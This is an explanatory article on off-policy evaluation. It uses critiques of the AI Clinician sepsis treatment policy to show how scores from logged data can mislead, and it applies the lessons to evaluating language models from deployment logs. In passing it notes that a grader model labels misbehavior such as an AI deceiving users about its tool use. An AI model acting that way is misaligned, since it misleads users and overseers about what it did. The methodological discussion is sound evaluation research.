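# What critiques of retrospective clinical RL policies teach about evaluating AI from logs

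## What is being judged when a treatment policy is scored from hospital records?

Off-policy evaluation is a set of statistical methods that use records of decisions made in one way to estimate how well another way would work. Medical researchers use it to score treatment rules that no doctor has yet followed. AI developers have a similar problem before each release, when they have stored conversations with the current model and want to know how its successor would do in the same situations. Many of the known weaknesses of such scores came to light in an argument over the AI Clinician, a program that recommends drug doses for patients with sepsis.

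### Sepsis, and why researchers turn to records

Sepsis is life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by infection. It often lowers blood pressure, which intensive care doctors treat with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that tighten the blood vessels. Doctors don't agree on how much of each to give or when to start vasopressors.

Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues (2026), in the international treatment guideline *Surviving Sepsis Campaign*, report about 49 million cases of sepsis and 13 million deaths a year. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) lists the guideline panel's dosing advice, which leaves doctors a lot of discretion. For patients in shock or with poor circulation, the panel suggests at least 30 mL of fluid per kilogram of body weight in the first three hours, based on low-certainty evidence. If blood pressure stays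 low after the initial fluid, it suggests vasopressors, based on very low-certainty evidence. If circulation is still poor after the 30 mL/kg, it accepts either a generous or a restrictive approach to further fluid. Two competent doctors can therefore treat the same patient quite differently, and hospital databases record many thousands of such differences, along with which patients survived.

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions, such as those made in treating a patient. A program usually learns by trial and error. It acts, observes what follows and adjusts. Nobody would allow that on intensive care patients, and even a supervised clinical trial needs some prior reason to think the new treatment rule may be better than ordinary care. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson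 and colleagues, 2018) starts from this constraint. Old hospital records are the obvious place to look for evidence before experimenting on anyone.

### The vocabulary, on one patient

Suppose a doctor reviews a septic patient every four hours. The *state* summarizes what matters about the patient at that moment, such as blood pressure, heart rate, laboratory results and age. The *action* is what the doctor then gives, here a dose of fluid and a dose of vasopressor, either of which can be zero. A *policy* is a rule that says which action to take in each state. The mathematics is the same whether that rule consists of a doctor's training and habits or a lookup table in a computer. A *trajectory* is the logged sequence of states and actions up to the final outcome. The *reward* is a number the researcher assigns to each step. In the sepsis example of Gottesman and colleagues, it is zero until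 the last step, when it is positive if the patient survives and negative if the patient dies.

The *value* of a policy is the average total reward it would bring if doctors actually followed it:

V(π) = E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T]

Here π is the policy, r_t is the reward at step t, T is the last step, and E is the average over the trajectories that π would produce.

The trajectories in a hospital database come from the *behavior policy*, which is how the doctors who treated those patients made decisions. The researcher wants to know the value of a *target policy*, which treated none of them. Off-policy evaluation estimates that value from the existing records, usually by giving more weight to patients whose doctors happened to act as the target policy would have. The score is therefore an estimate about treatment that never took place, and nobody can tell from the score alone when it is wrong.

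Researchers choose how to define states and actions, and that choice can greatly change the learned policy. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients' measurements into 100 clusters, treated each cluster as a state and learned a policy. When they repeated the procedure with different random starting points for the clustering, the new policies agreed with the original on treatment only about 26% of the time. With 200 clusters, agreement with the original fell to about 14%, even though the patients and algorithm were the same.

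In another experiment, the group let the program decide only when to intubate patients (insert a breathing tube). It recommended intubation noticeably more often than the doctors had. The program had identified patients who needed more care, but intubation was the only treatment it could recommend. The excess disappeared once the researchers added fluids and vasopressors to the available actions.

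### Building the AI Clinician

*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2018) used two American databases. The team learned the policy from 17,083 sepsis admissions in MIMIC-III, an open collection of admissions to a Boston teaching hospital between 2001 and 2012. They held back the second database, the eICU Research Institute database (eRI), for a final test. eRI is run by Philips and covers 459 intensive care units. The team excluded 331 of those units because their records of drugs and fluids were too patchy, and kept 79,073 admissions from the other 128.

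The team cut each patient's record into 4-hour periods, covering up to 72 hours around the estimated onset of sepsis, with 48 variables per period. A clustering algorithm sorted these periods into 750 patient states, and the team added two end states, death and discharge. They divided each of the two treatments into five dose levels (none, plus four quartiles of the doses doctors had given), which makes 25 possible combinations. Each trajectory ended with a reward of +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if the patient had died. eRI has no 90-day follow-up, so the team used death in hospital there.

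Next they counted how often each dose combination in each state led to each possible next state, leaving out transitions that occurred fewer than five times. These counts served as a crude simulation of an intensive care unit, giving the probability of each next state for any state and commonly used dose. They then used policy iteration, a standard algorithm, to find the action in each state with the highest expected reward over the rest of the stay. They discounted rewards by 1% per period, so later rewards counted slightly less than earlier ones.

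The learned policy depends on chance, because the clustering and the random 80% of MIMIC-III used for training both vary from run to run. The team therefore built 500 models. They scored each model's policy on the remaining 20% with weighted importance sampling, a form of off-policy evaluation, and kept the policy whose estimated value had the highest 95% lower confidence bound. For scoring, they softened each policy so that it took its preferred action 99% of the time and spread the other 1% over the remaining actions. Without that step, a single disagreement between doctor and policy would have removed a patient from the calculation.

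The study used off-policy evaluation to choose the best of 500 candidate policies, and then used it again on eRI as evidence that the chosen policy was better than the doctors. The highest of 500 noisy estimates tends to be high partly by luck, so the paper's case depends heavily on the separate test on eRI.

### What the authors claimed

On eRI, the doctors' policy had a median estimated value of 56.9, and the AI Clinician's had 84.5. After a full 72 hours of records, which is 18 periods, discounting shrinks the reward for a survivor from 100 to about 84 and the penalty for a death by the same amount. In eRI, 16.4% of patients died in hospital, which corresponds to a value of about 57, very close to the value reported for the doctors.

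By the same arithmetic, a value of 84.5 means that almost nobody dies under the policy. The conversion is rough because shorter stays lose less to the discount, but even with no discount, 84.5 would correspond to a death rate of about 8%, half of what the hospitals recorded. Komorowski and colleagues wrote that all attempts over the previous 10 to 15 years to develop new treatments that lower sepsis mortality had failed. The estimator needs close scrutiny because its result implies that a change of dosing could at least halve that mortality.

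The AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave. Patients in eRI were on vasopressors 17% of the time, and would have been on them 30% of the time under its recommendations. In a simpler comparison, mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones, and it rose as doses moved further above or below the recommendation.

The team concluded from these results that the value of the program's chosen treatment was "on average reliably higher than human clinicians" and that its recommendations could improve outcomes. One of the team's own checks gave weaker support. A hospital database does not record how likely a doctor was to choose each dose, so researchers must estimate those probabilities, which are called the behavior policy. The team tried 500 versions of that estimate with one fixed AI policy, and the AI policy's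 lower confidence bound exceeded the doctors' upper bound in 66.4% of them.

Imperial College London, where most of the team worked, made a stronger claim to the public. Its press release, Wighton's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, reported that the system matched or beat the doctors' decision 98 per cent of the time, and quoted the senior author, Aldo Faisal, saying that the team wanted to commercialise it. A reader would take the 98 per cent as a judgement of individual bedside decisions, but an estimate of average value cannot show how good each decision was.

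The 2018 paper called for prospective evaluation in clinical trials and acknowledged that doctors would not yet have had some of the laboratory values in the data when they made their decisions. Replying to critics in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) described the work as a proof of concept and the system as "nowhere near ready as a medical device". They also stressed that they had restricted the program to treatments that doctors gave fairly often. These caveats are fair and narrow the disagreement. Nobody in the dispute thought that hospitals should start using the program, but the two sides disagreed about whether the retrospective score was good evidence that the policy was better.

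### The order of events

The warnings about method came before the AI Clinician, the system they are now best known for. Komorowski and Celi had already worked on a forerunner, described in *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment* (Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues, 2017), which was presented at a machine learning conference. In May 2018 Gottesman and colleagues posted their critique of evaluation methods. Komorowski, Celi and Faisal, three of the five people who wrote the AI Clinician paper, co-wrote that critique. The AI Clinician paper appeared online on 22 October 2018. In January 2019 the same three co-wrote *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019), which gave readers of such studies a short set of questions to ask. On 8 February *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies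 for sepsis* (Jeter, Josef and colleagues, 2019) criticized the AI Clinician paper directly, starting from the odd fact that a policy of giving no drugs had usually scored higher than the doctors. Komorowski and colleagues replied on 6 March.

That exchange was partly about access to code. Jeter's group asked for the code on 31 October 2018 and received a link on 4 February 2019. By then they had built their own version, which used 1-hour periods and 5,366 patients who had all received both fluids and vasopressors. Komorowski and colleagues objected that a different model on a different group of patients could not show whether their results were reproducible. They were right about that, but most of Jeter's objections concern the scoring method and do not depend on the reproduction.

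### From patients to conversations

When people use a language model, its deployment logs record their prompts, the model's responses, its calls to outside tools such as web search, and any feedback they leave. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI study, analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of the company's GPT-5 series between August 2025 and March 2026. Most of its experiments used only conversations from ChatGPT users who let the company use their data to improve its models, with identifying details removed. It also left out temporary chats, employees, enterprise customers, traffic through the programming interface and the coding product Codex, and any conversation with an attached file. Like the hospitals that remained in eRI, these conversations are a filtered sample. They also omit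 much of the context outside the conversation. For example, if a response depended on the state of an outside tool, developers may be unable to restore that state later.

The clinical terms carry over easily to evaluating AI from logs. The deployed model corresponds to the doctor, the candidate model to the learned policy, and the user's situation to the patient.

| Term | Sepsis records | Deployment logs |
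|---|---|---|
| State | The patient's condition in a 4-hour period | The user's situation, as far as the conversation so far reveals it |
| Action | A dose of fluid and a dose of vasopressor | The model's next response or tool call |
| Behavior policy | The treating doctors | The deployed model |
| Target policy | The learned dosing rule | The candidate model |
| Trajectory | One stay in intensive care | One conversation, or one run by an AI agent |
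| Outcome | Survival or death | A user's rating, or a grader's label |

The two cases match least well in the last row. Whether a patient died does not depend on anyone's opinion of the treatment, but a chat log rarely shows what happened to the user. Williams and colleagues had another language model read the final response in each conversation and label it for 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as deceiving the user about tool use. They estimate how often each kind occurs, a quantity that depends on the grader as well as the model under test. User ratings have a different weakness, which Jin and Syrgkanis (2026) describe in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*. The same facts about a user can influence both which model the user picks and how the user judges the answer, much as severe illness leads to both higher doses and more deaths.

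Logs also differ in how much information they contain about each choice. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) distinguishes logs that include the probability of the choice, logs that include alternatives the system generated but never sent, and cases where an analyst can rerun the system on the old situation. Hospital records offer none of these, since no one can return a 2008 patient to the same doctor for a new decision. A developer, however, can give a language model an old conversation and generate a new response.

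Few people outside an AI developer can examine its conversation logs. Jeter's group could examine the AI Clinician because MIMIC-III is open to researchers, but OpenAI notes on its alignment blog that user conversations are private and that labs usually cannot share them with outside evaluators. Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public collection of chats, as a substitute. They found that predictions based on it were weaker than those based on OpenAI's own logs but still informative.

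## How many patients does the score really rest on?

Most of the scores in this dispute come from importance sampling, which weights each patient's outcome by how closely the doctors' decisions match the policy being evaluated. If the doctors' decisions often differ from the policy's, a handful of patients can receive almost all the weight. The score is then no more reliable than one from a small group of patients, even if the database contains thousands.

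### Reweighting the doctors' patients

Suppose 100 patients are in the same state, and their doctors gave 20 of them a vasopressor, while the target policy would give it to 80. Weighting each treated patient by 4 (0.8/0.2) and each untreated patient by 0.25 (0.2/0.8) makes the group look like 80 treated patients and 20 untreated ones. The weighted average outcome estimates what the target policy would have achieved, provided the state includes everything that influenced both the doctors' choice and the outcome.

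A stay in intensive care involves many such decisions. Write β(a|s) for the probability that doctors choose action a in state s, and π(a|s) for the same probability under the target policy. The probability of a whole trajectory is a long product, in which the probability of each choice alternates with the probability of the patient's response to it. The response to a given dose in a given state is the same whoever chose the dose, so those factors cancel when one divides the trajectory's probability under π by its probability under β. Only the choices remain:

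w = [π(a₀|s₀) / β(a₀|s₀)] × [π(a₁|s₁) / β(a₁|s₁)] × … × [π(a_T|s_T) / β(a_T|s_T)]

This is the importance weight. Because of the cancellation, researchers can compute it without any model of the disease. The plain estimator multiplies each patient's total reward R by the patient's weight and averages over all n patients:

V̂(π) = (1/n) × Σ wᵢRᵢ

The estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many hypothetical databases of the same size equals the true value. The proof starts from the true value, which is the sum of P_π(τ) × R(τ) over all trajectories τ, where P_π(τ) is the probability of τ under the target policy. Multiplying and dividing each term by P_β(τ), the probability of τ under the doctors' policy, turns the sum into the average of w × R over the doctors' patients. This step fails if the target policy ever takes an action that doctors never take, because P_β(τ) would then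 be zero.

### One disagreement is enough

A learned policy is usually deterministic, meaning it recommends a single dose combination in each state. π is then 1 for the recommended action and 0 for every other, and a single zero makes the whole product zero. So a patient drops out of the calculation if the doctor departed from the recommendation once, even in the last four hours of a three-day stay.

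Suppose doctors take the recommended action 70% of the time, which is close agreement when there are 25 possible dose combinations. The chance of agreeing on all 13 decisions is 0.7¹³, or about 1%. In a test set of 3,855 patients, about 37 would match, and each would count 103 times. If agreement falls to 50%, the chance of matching on every decision drops to 1 in 8,192, and the test set would contain 0.47 matching patients on average.

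The 50% case also shows that an unbiased estimator can be of little use to a researcher with only one database. Its estimates average to the right value over all possible databases, but in about 62% of databases of this size no patient matches and the estimate is zero. If exactly one patient matches and survives, with a reward of 100, the estimate is 8,192 × 100 / 3,855, or about 212, on a scale that ends at 100. If that patient dies, the estimate is about −212.

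The variance of the weights grows exponentially with the number of decisions. If doctors take the recommended action with probability p at each of k steps, the variance is 1/pᵏ − 1. At 70% agreement that is about 7 after 6 steps, 102 after 13 and 1,250 after 20. At 50%, every extra step doubles the number of records needed for the same precision. Sepsis makes this worse because the only reward comes at the end, so a patient whose treatment matched for the first two days and then diverged contributes nothing to the plain estimator.

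### Estimators with less variance

Statisticians have several ways to tame the weights, and most of them introduce some bias. Weighted importance sampling, which the AI Clinician team used, divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients:

V̂(π) = Σ wᵢRᵢ / Σ wᵢ

The result stays within the range of the observed rewards, so the lone survivor in the example above gives an estimate of 100 instead of 212. But if a database held only one patient, the weight would cancel and the estimate would be that patient's outcome, which reflects the doctors' policy more than the target policy. This bias fades as the database grows, a property called consistency.

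Per-decision importance sampling weights each reward only by the ratios up to that moment, since later decisions cannot affect an earlier reward. Without normalization, it stays unbiased and helps a lot when rewards arrive throughout, as they might in controlling blood sugar. When the only reward is survival at the end, the weight is still the full product of the ratios. Researchers can also normalize the weights at each step, but this brings back the bias of the weighted estimator.

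A per-horizon version compares only patients whose stays were the same length, then weights each group by its share of the records. This keeps short stays from outweighing long ones, but it assumes that the new policy would not change how long patients stay.

Doubly robust estimators start from a model's prediction and use the weighted records to correct it. Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, give the recursive form:

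V_DR(s_t) = V̂(s_t) + ρ_t × [r_t + γV_DR(s_{t+1}) − Q̂(s_t, a_t)]

Here V̂ is the model's prediction from the current state, Q̂ is its prediction once the doctor's action is known, ρ_t is the probability ratio for that one decision and γ is the discount. If the model predicts well, the bracket is small and a large ratio adds little error. The estimate is right on average if either the model or the doctors' probabilities are correct, hence the name. With few matching patients, though, little data is available to correct the model, so the estimate keeps the model's errors. Riachi and colleagues add that errors in the estimated doctors' probabilities also bias this estimator.

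Fitted Q evaluation uses no weights and instead learns Q̂ for the target policy from the records, one step at a time. Tang and Wiens (2021), in *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, compared the popular estimators on a sepsis task and found that fitted Q evaluation ranked candidate policies most reliably but required a lot of computation. Ranking candidates is easier than showing that the best of them beats the doctors, and the method's estimates for treatments with few records are still guesses.

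These estimators are still the standard tools. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) scores sepsis policies with weighted, weighted per-decision and doubly robust estimates. *Quotient DAGs for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) makes some progress on variance. It reports that a variant called forward-flow importance sampling cut the typical error on two simulated sepsis benchmarks, from 0.291 to 0.057 on one and from 0.053 to 0.027 on the other. Measuring this error requires knowing a policy's true value, which is available in a simulator but not in a hospital database.

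### Twenty-five patients out of 3,855

Gottesman and colleagues measured how bad the problem is on real records from 19,275 sepsis patients in MIMIC-III. They split the patients at random 50 times, each time using 80% to learn a policy over 750 states and the remaining 3,855 to score it. They scored each policy with per-decision and doubly robust estimators, in plain and weighted versions, and with a purely model-based estimate.

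With rewards of +100 for survival and −100 for death, every policy's value must lie between −100 and +100. The plain estimates fell outside that range by many orders of magnitude. The weighted estimates looked plausible because their weights were normalized, but normalizing doesn't increase the number of patients behind an estimate. Gottesman and colleagues warned that plain estimates this far out of range are also a reason to distrust the weighted ones.

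They then compared the learned policy with the doctors' policy, random treatment and no treatment. The learned policy seemed to do best under the weighted doubly robust estimator. On the same patients, its lead disappeared under the weighted per-decision estimator, which uses no model, and treating nobody scored highest. That odd result depends on which patients go untreated in practice.

On average, only 25 of the 3,855 test patients had a non-zero weight under the learned policy. To see how much of this was due to the learned policy, the team also scored the deterministic policy closest to the doctors, which always takes the doctors' most common action in each state. Even under that policy, only 167 patients had a non-zero weight.

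The patients who counted also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 four-hour periods against 13 for the whole group. The 167 averaged 6. Short stays offer fewer chances to disagree. If the chance of agreement is 50% in each period, a stay of 3 periods is 1,024 times as likely to match throughout as a stay of 13. In theory, giving the rare long match an enormous weight corrects for this, but a database of this size may not contain one. The score then describes people who left intensive care, or died, within about a day.

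Even with 25 typical patients weighted equally, a policy that halved mortality would be hard to distinguish from one that changed nothing. At the group's death rate of 21%, the standard error would be about 8 percentage points.

The model-based estimate had a much smaller variance, but a footnote in the critique shows that it could not be right. The experiment discounted rewards by 5% per period. If a fraction m of patients die after an average of 13 periods, the value should be roughly

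V ≈ 0.95¹³ × (100 × (1 − m) − 100 × m)

At 21% mortality this gives 30, which agrees with the estimate for the doctors. With no deaths it gives 51. The model's estimate for the learned policy was about 70. To reach that, the policy would have to save every patient and cut the average stay from 13 periods to about 7 (fewer than 6, according to Gottesman and colleagues). Anyone who knows the discount, the death rate and the average stay can run this check quickly.

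### Effective sample size

Gottesman and colleagues use "effective sample size" for the number of patients with a non-zero weight. The usual definition, due to the statistician Leslie Kish, also takes account of how unequal the weights are:

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

Four patients with equal weights have an effective sample size of 4. With weights of 97, 1, 1 and 1, it falls to 1.06, because the first patient almost entirely determines the result. The effective sample size can't exceed the number of non-zero weights, so in that experiment it is at most 25.

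The distinction matters most when researchers soften a policy, as the AI Clinician team did by having it take its preferred action 99% of the time. No weight is then exactly zero, so a simple count includes every patient. In the earlier example with 70% agreement over 13 decisions, if doctors spread the other 30% evenly over the remaining 24 dose combinations, softening raises the count from 37 patients to all 3,855, but the effective sample size only from about 37 to about 48. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) instead softens the learned policy by mixing in a small share ε of the doctors' own policy. Each disagreement then multiplies a patient's weight by about ε instead of zero. The study also records the effective sample size and uses a selection rule that rejects models whose high scores come with excessive variance.

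The effective sample size can be small even when stays are short and involve few decisions. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, evaluated drug policies for 44,894 stroke patients with only two decisions each. The effective sample size was 93.6, or 0.21% of the patients, against a commonly recommended minimum of 10%. Rhee gave up on importance sampling as the main method and relied on fitted Q evaluation. The percentage is a useful warning sign, but precision depends on the effective sample size itself, so 10% would be plenty with a million patients but not with 300.

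Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, had a language model propose doses and a second model choose among them. For some of the policies they scored, the effective sample size was 1.0 out of 500 test patients. It was low for every policy that differed from their model of the doctors, including one trained to imitate doctors. This was even after they limited each probability ratio to between 1/20 and 20, which itself adds bias. Their main score is a weighted doubly robust estimate, and with weights this concentrated, the score is a model's prediction plus a correction from very few patients. They list the low effective sample size among their limitations.

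The most reliable way to increase the number of patients behind the score is to evaluate policies that stay close to what doctors already do, as Gottesman and colleagues recommended. *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (2025) builds its target policies from the few treatments doctors choose most often for each group of patients. Such policies can make only modest changes to current practice, but the records contain evidence about them.

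### Estimating what the doctors would have done

Everything so far has treated β as known, but for hospital records it is itself an estimate. Researchers fit a model of how treatment varies among patients who look alike in the records. (A language model can report the exact probability of each token it generates, though a long response is then a product of hundreds of ratios.)

Small errors in β also compound with each decision. If doctors choose an action 70% of the time and the model estimates 64%, the ratio is 9% too high, and after 13 such decisions the weight is more than three times what it should be. Normalizing would remove this error if it were the same for every patient, but it varies.

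Raghu, Gottesman and colleagues (2018), in *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, tested how much errors in the estimated action probabilities affect the estimated value of a policy. They began with an artificial task in which an agent moves around a map for 15 steps, so that they knew the true probabilities. An average error of 0.06 in the estimated probabilities could change the estimated value by more than 50%.

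They then tested the models on sepsis records, where the true probabilities are unknown. To estimate them, they took 500 patient states, found the 150 most similar states in the test data for each one, and counted which doses doctors had given. They compared each model with these estimates using total variation distance, the share of probability that a model puts on the wrong doses. For the least sick patients, a neural network misplaced 21% of the probability. For the sickest, who have the fewest records, it misplaced 43%. Nearest neighbors, a simpler method that looks up similar past patients, misplaced 13% and 20% for the same two groups. The comparison somewhat favors nearest neighbors, because the estimates of the true probabilities also came from counting nearest neighbors.

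Another experiment by Raghu and colleagues avoids that objection. They divided the patients into two sets and treated the doctors of one set as the target policy, to be scored on the patients of the other. The policy's true value was known because those doctors' own patients had recorded outcomes. With a random split, the mean squared error was 2.48 using nearest neighbors and 4.04 using the neural network. When the two sets differed in vasopressor use, the errors were 2.04 and 4.65, respectively. A doubly robust estimator removed the difference between the two methods, but only because its outcome model dominated the result. That model was poor in the split by vasopressor use, where the error was 3.90 with either method.

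The largest weight Rhee found in the stroke study was 9.8 × 10¹⁴. The target policy's probabilities cannot exceed 1, so the fitted model of the doctors' choices must have given that patient's actual pair of treatments a probability of at most about one in 10¹⁵. Yet that pair occurred among fewer than 45,000 patients. Rhee attributes the small effective sample size to a drug option that only 2.5% of patients received, but choosing a 2.5% option twice produces a weight of 1,600 at most. The rest of the weight probably comes from overconfidence in the fitted model. Pei and colleagues guard against this by setting a minimum probability of one in 10,000 for every action.

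The only published check on this point for the AI Clinician is the test with 500 versions of the doctors' policy. In about a third of them, the evidence for the program's advantage did not meet the team's own standard.

### Testing the AI Clinician team's defense

Komorowski and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that weighted importance sampling can be biased and that their confidence intervals might be too. In their 2019 reply to Jeter's group, they defended the method, arguing that consistency matters more than unbiasedness and that bootstrapping gives accurate intervals with less data than exact methods need. Bootstrapping means drawing many new samples from the same patients, with replacement, and recomputing the estimate each time. To show that the recommended treatments were not rare, they reported that in 513 of the 750 states more than 5% of patients had received the recommended dose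 combination.

That last point matters for whether the program could learn anything about a treatment, but it does little to support the score. Three decisions in a row, each of which doctors make 5% of the time, occur in one patient out of 8,000. In the 2018 paper, patients in eRI received close to the recommended vasopressor dose 58% of the time and close to the recommended fluid dose 36% of the time, so both were close at most 36% of the time. In the reply, the average stay is about 14 periods. At 36% agreement, we would expect 0.05 complete 14-period matches among all 79,073 patients. The study's dose categories are wider than its definition of "close", so the true agreement may be higher, but even 50% would give only about five matches.

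Jeter and colleagues argued that the estimator lets a policy avoid being evaluated on hard cases, because patients who died despite the best care lower the doctors' score but not the score of a policy that would have treated them differently. Komorowski and colleagues answered that the estimator ignores disagreements whether the doctors or the policy chose better. They would be right given unlimited data and correct probabilities, because the few very sick patients whose treatment matched the policy's would get enough weight to represent the rest. But a small dataset may contain no such patients, and then the objection from Jeter's group is justified.

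Consistency has the same limitation. A consistent estimator converges on the right answer as the data grow, but if the policy and the clinicians agree on each decision 50% of the time, a database would need about 800,000 stays to contain 100 that match on all 13 decisions.

Bootstrapping can't make up for having too few patients either. If one patient has nearly all the weight, about 63% of the resamples include that patient and give almost the same estimate, so relying on so few patients makes the confidence interval narrow.

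The published figures look as if the estimates depended on very few patients. A survivor with H periods of records contributes a discounted reward of 100 × 0.99^(H−1), so an estimate that depends on a single survivor can take only a few values. Komorowski and colleagues reported an interquartile range of 84.3 to 87.7 for the program on eRI. When they shifted the slow laboratory results by four hours as a check, the median was 85.1, with a range of 85.1 to 86.0.

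| Periods of records | Reward of a single survivor | Nearest published figure |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 84.3 | 84.3, lower quartile of the main result |
| 17 | 85.1 | 85.1, median and lower quartile of the laboratory check |
| 16 | 86.0 | 86.0, upper quartile of the laboratory check |
| 14 | 87.8 | 87.7, upper quartile of the main result |

All four quartiles are within 0.1 of a value that a single survivor could produce. In the laboratory check, at least a quarter of the resampled estimates agreed to within a tenth of a point. An average over thousands of patients, some of whom died, would be unlikely to produce these results. Most likely, one survivor, or a few with stays of the same length, dominated many of the resamples. This is an inference from rounded numbers, and the main median of 84.5 does not fit the pattern. The effective sample size would show whether this happened, but Rhee lists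 it as unreported for the AI Clinician, and Philips restricts access to the full eRI data.

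## What can records say about treatments doctors rarely gave?

A larger database would eventually make up for a shortage of matching patients, as long as doctors sometimes do what the target policy recommends. If they never do, a database of any size contains no information about how the recommended treatment would turn out. This second problem, called a lack of support, helps explain an odd result in the AI Clinician paper: a policy of giving nobody any drugs usually scored higher than the doctors.

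### Support and variance

Support, which statisticians also call positivity or overlap, is a condition on every state that patients can reach under the target policy:

if π(a|s) > 0, then β(a|s) > 0

Evaluating a policy from records requires that doctors sometimes took each action the policy might take, in the same state. (A language model gives almost any response some probability, but often far too little for the response to appear in a log.) *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* (2026), a statistics paper, stresses that this condition applies to treatments and patients jointly. If every patient who received a high vasopressor dose had low blood pressure, even thousands of their records don't show what high doses do at normal blood pressure. The paper also points out that describing patients in more detail makes it easier to adjust for how sick they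 were, but leaves fewer comparable patients for each treatment. The AI Clinician's 750 states and 25 dose combinations make 18,750 pairs, and its training data had only about 10 four-hour periods per pair.

An invented example shows how a lack of support differs from high variance. Of 1,000 patients, 700 are mildly ill and 300 severely ill. Doctors give drugs to half of the mild patients and all of the severe ones. 5% of mild patients die, with or without drugs, and 40% of severe patients die, so overall mortality is 15.5%. To evaluate a policy of giving no drugs, we give each of the 350 untreated mild patients a weight of 2 and everyone else a weight of zero. The weighted estimate of mortality is 5%, about a third of the doctors' figure, but nobody knows how severe patients would fare without drugs because all of them were treated.

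With a million patients, the estimate would still be 5%, with a very narrow confidence interval. The true figure could be anywhere from 3.5%, if every severe patient survived without treatment, to 33.5%, if they all died. *DOLCE* (2025), a paper on off-policy evaluation, calls this kind of bias irreducible because the data contain no information about outcomes in the unsupported region.

The raw weights do give a warning. Their average over the doctors' patients tends towards

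E[w] = Σ P_β(τ) × P_π(τ)/P_β(τ) = Σ P_π(τ)

where both sums cover only the trajectories that can occur under the doctors. With full support the total is 1. In the example it is 0.7, because 30% of patients have no untreated counterparts. Normalizing the weights removes the warning and lets the mild patients stand for everyone. With few matching patients, though, the average weight is too noisy to be of much use as a check.

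### Why a learner may leave the sickest untreated

Gottesman and colleagues noticed that their learned sepsis policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the patients with the worst organ failure. Doctors treat most of these patients aggressively and many die anyway, so the records contain many deaths after aggressive treatment and almost no cases where doctors withheld it. The program's estimate for withholding treatment may therefore come from a few exceptional patients, or from a neural network's extrapolation from milder cases. If that estimate is better than the poor results of aggressive treatment, the program recommends withholding.

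Learning algorithms make such errors more likely because they choose the action with the highest estimated value. Suppose that half the patients in some state survive whatever the dose, and that the records contain ten rare doses with three patients each. All three patients on a particular dose survive with probability 1 in 8, so there is a 74% chance that this happens for at least one of the ten doses. The algorithm would then estimate 100% survival for that dose and recommend it, and this estimate would raise the estimated value of every earlier state that can lead there.

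The AI Clinician team tried to prevent this by leaving out transitions that occurred fewer than five times. In *ICU-Sepsis*, Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas (2024) rebuilt the same kind of simulator from about 17,000 MIMIC-III patients and tested different thresholds. With a threshold of 5, 96% of virtual patients survived under the best policy, compared with 77% of patients in the records. The virtual patients' average stay was 24.8 periods, or about 99 hours, although the AI Clinician's records cover at most 72 hours per patient. With a threshold of 20, survival under the best policy fell to 88% and the average stay to 11 periods.

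Choudhary and colleagues suspected that the policy had exploited rare actions that happened to end well. To test this, they removed allowed actions at random, repeating this 32 times for each policy. Results varied more in the simulator with the lower threshold, as expected if the best policy there depended on a few lucky transitions. The AI Clinician's score on eRI came from a different method, so the experiment doesn't directly explain that score. But the experiment suggests that a threshold of five leaves in enough rare doses to mislead a learner.

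### How giving no drugs outscored the doctors

Komorowski and colleagues included the zero-drug policy only for comparison, alongside random treatment. Jeter's group took the zero-drug policy's success as a sign that something was wrong with either the model or the scoring.

The explanation lies in who keeps a non-zero weight. A zero-drug policy matches only patients who received no fluid and no vasopressor in any period, and these are mostly people whom doctors judged well enough to do without. If the records contain no severely ill patient who went untreated, the estimator has nobody to weight up, and normalization hides the gap just as it does in the invented example. (If untreated patients are also healthier than treated ones in the same state, the score is inflated further, but that is a problem of confounding.)

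Komorowski and colleagues gave essentially the same explanation of why the zero-drug policy scored so well in their 2019 reply. The two sides disagree about whether the AI policy's score is inflated in the same way.

Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2021), in *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control*, described a more dangerous version of the problem, in which a policy that withheld treatment only from critically ill patients would also score misleadingly well. Doctors rarely withhold treatment from these patients, who account for most of the deaths, so the evaluation would give them weights close to zero. Partly for this reason, the paper omits off-policy evaluation.

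### Does the AI policy benefit in the same way?

Jeter and colleagues argued that the program can learn to "game the system" by disagreeing with doctors about the hard cases. This is mistaken as an account of training, because the AI Clinician learned by policy iteration on transition counts, which doesn't use importance weights. But its developers then chose the policy with the best importance-sampling score out of 500, which favors any policy that happens to disagree with doctors about patients who later died. The problem can therefore arise even if no program learns to exploit it.

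Their reproduction adds little to this argument. They built it to find out why giving no drugs had scored higher than the doctors' treatment, but all 5,366 of their patients had received both drugs. No patient's treatment matches a zero-drug policy from start to finish, so the weighted estimate for such a policy would be zero divided by zero. They could still compare their own learned policy with the doctors' treatment. Mortality in this sicker group was 40%, which corresponds to a value of 15 to 20. The best learned policy scored 40, which corresponds to roughly 30% mortality.

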